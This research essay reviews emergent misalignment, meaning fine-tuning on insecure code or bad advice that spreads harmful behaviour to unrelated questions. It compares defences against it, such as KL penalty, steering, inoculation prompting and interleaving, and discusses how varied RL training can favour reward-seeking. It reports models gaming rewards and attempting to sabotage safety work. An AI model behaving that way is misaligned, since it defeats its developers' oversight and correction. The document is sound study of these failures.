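Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave harmfully in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to answer ordinary coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including suggestions of self-harm and racist and sexist opinions.

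Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on whole responses, so the training didn't single out the flawed lines. The flaws were also confined to one kind of task, yet the resulting change in behavior extended beyond it.

The strength of the effect depends on both the data and the model. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four equally sized sets of subtly harmful examples, then asked it general questions. The model gave harmful answers 4% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 20% after bad medical advice, 25% after bad legal advice and 26% after bad security advice. Betley and colleagues found the effect much stronger in GPT-4o than in smaller open models, though others later produced it consistently in models with only half a billion parameters.

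Reinforcement learning can have a similar result. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Jagadeesh and colleagues summarize an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who trained models first on documents about reward hacking and then on real coding environments that the models could exploit. According to the summary, other misconduct, including attempts to sabotage safety work, appeared at about the same point in training as the hacking.

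One explanation is that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that broad misbehaviour requires smaller changes to the weights and is more stable. This fits the earlier example, in which a topic weight and a shared weight both contribute to the output. If the shared weight has three times as much influence (*a* = 3), training on a single topic produces a change of 1.8 on an unseen topic, out of a possible 2. Several groups have found internal features that could act like the shared weight and that correspond to something like a malicious character. OpenAI researchers suppressed or induced the misbehaviour by adjusting a few of these features.

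The same explanation could apply to the health-only result, with features for honesty or care in place of malice. But the evidence for one shared good disposition is weaker. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between two evaluations. That is higher than chance would produce, but a model's score on one evaluation is usually a weak predictor of its score on another.

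### Keeping a change narrow, and what it costs

Kaczér and colleagues tested ways to confine the harmful behaviour to the domain it was trained on. In the terms used here, they were trying to turn a disposition back into a local change. The main methods were:

- A KL penalty for drifting from the original model on the training text.
- Preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that the weights have less need to learn it, and removes it afterwards.
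- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and drops that instruction afterwards.
- Interleaving, which mixes in ordinary, harmless examples equal to 5% of the training data. In a refined version, the researchers picked examples that deliberately misaligned models found much less probable than the original model did, and left out refusals.

The first two columns of results below are averages over the four harmful datasets. The last two measure the negative effect on two kinds of harmless training: learning algebra in which the operators have swapped meanings, and learning school maths by reinforcement learning.

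| Method | Harmful answers, general questions | Harmful answers, trained domain | Swapped algebra | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 91.3% |
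| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | not tested |

The KL penalty worked by limiting every change. It halved the harmful behaviour in the trained domain and prevented the model from learning the swapped algebra. It did no such damage when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, so the damage depends on how far the new task is from what the model already does. The protection may not last, because Soligo and colleagues found that the misbehaviour became general again after a little more training without the penalty.

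Preventive steering worked well in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it drove the score far below the untrained model's 66.3%. Inoculation prompting had little downside but left most of the broad misbehaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model, though it worked better in a 32-billion-parameter one. What a model learns under a cue in the training prompt can spread to prompts without that cue, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

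Interleaving selected examples came closest to a purely local change, since the model still misbehaved as much in the trained domain but hardly at all elsewhere. Random examples were nearly as effective, but answers became less coherent as the share of random examples in the data grew. The maths results average three runs, and every other score comes from a single run.

Interleaving may have succeeded because ordinary examples teach the model where a change should stop. In the shared-weight example, training on one topic changes behaviour on an unseen topic by 1, but by only 0.2 if training also includes eight ordinary topics on which the behaviour has to stay the same.

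Varying the training data should be useful for localized feedback too. A developer who flags exclamation marks in legal summaries could mix in birthday messages that keep theirs, so that the model doesn't learn to drop them everywhere. For honesty, the developer would want the lesson to generalize, and could spread the feedback over many subjects, as Mask-DPO's results with more topics suggest.

### What varied training favours

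Varied training can also spread unwanted traits. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Separating these pressures is meant to help developers find the one that is spreading a bad trait and act on it directly. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines.

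The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A model that infers what the grader rewards can use the same approach in a maths problem, a coding task and a medical conversation, whereas a trick for one coding test doesn't work elsewhere.

A simplified calculation, separate from the framework itself, shows why compute has to be fixed. Say training consists of 60 updates, and each makes any strategy that earns reward in that environment 1.1 times as likely relative to the alternatives. The general strategy earns reward everywhere. Each environment also has its own trick, which starts out 100 times as likely as the general strategy:

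| Environments | Updates favouring the general strategy | Updates favouring each trick | More likely after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | The trick, by 100 to 1 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | The trick, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 60 | 6 | The general strategy, by 1.7 to 1 |

If compute is fixed, adding environments leaves fewer updates for each trick, while every update still benefits the general strategy. The calculation assumes that learning transfers perfectly between environments and that both strategies get full credit from every update. In practice, a policy rarely tries an unlikely strategy, so that strategy has fewer chances to earn reward.

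*Physics of RL* explores this with an earlier mathematical toy model. The less likely reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to prevail. The boundary was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales for both quantities, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability required multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

Varied training data can therefore make a change more general without making it the change the developer wanted. Marking errors in a hundred different tasks might teach a model to be accurate, or to write whatever annotators tend not to mark. Both strategies work across tasks, and they differ only where annotators miss an error or mark a true statement as an error.

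Variety also isn't always necessary. The health-only run and the insecure-code experiment both produced broad changes from one domain, presumably because the model already had features that linked that domain to many others. OpenAI's results also don't show that twelve domains worked better than one, because the two runs' average gains come from different sets of evaluations and the other 95% of the data was varied in both runs.

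### What this implies about marking parts of a response

None of these studies varied where the feedback applied while keeping the data fixed, so they can't show whether a model generalizes more or less broadly from feedback on one sentence than from a score for the whole response.

They do show that other choices can have large effects. OpenAI got broad gains from one reward and no significant gains from another when training on the same conversations. Adding 5% of selected ordinary data to the same harmful examples cut the broad misbehaviour by about 95%. If a study of span marks finds only a local fix, the cause could therefore be a narrow dataset or ordinary examples mixed into the training. The same marks might have produced a disposition with a different data mix.

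It also seems unlikely that localized feedback inherently has only local effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model on responses whose only intended fault was a hidden security flaw, and its behaviour changed far outside coding. Training on the flawed lines alone would remove the loss on the surrounding code, but it would still update the same weights towards writing flawed code. It is unclear whether the change would spread as far, because the surrounding code might help the model connect the flaw to deceiving a user who had asked for help.

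That experiment would require fairly few resources. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on whole insecure programs and another on the same programs with everything masked except the flawed lines. Once both copies wrote insecure code equally often, researchers could ask them the same general questions. OpenAI's trait conversations would allow a similar test with rewards. A grader could identify the sentences that met or broke each criterion. One copy of the model would then receive its reward on those sentences, while another received the same total for the whole response.
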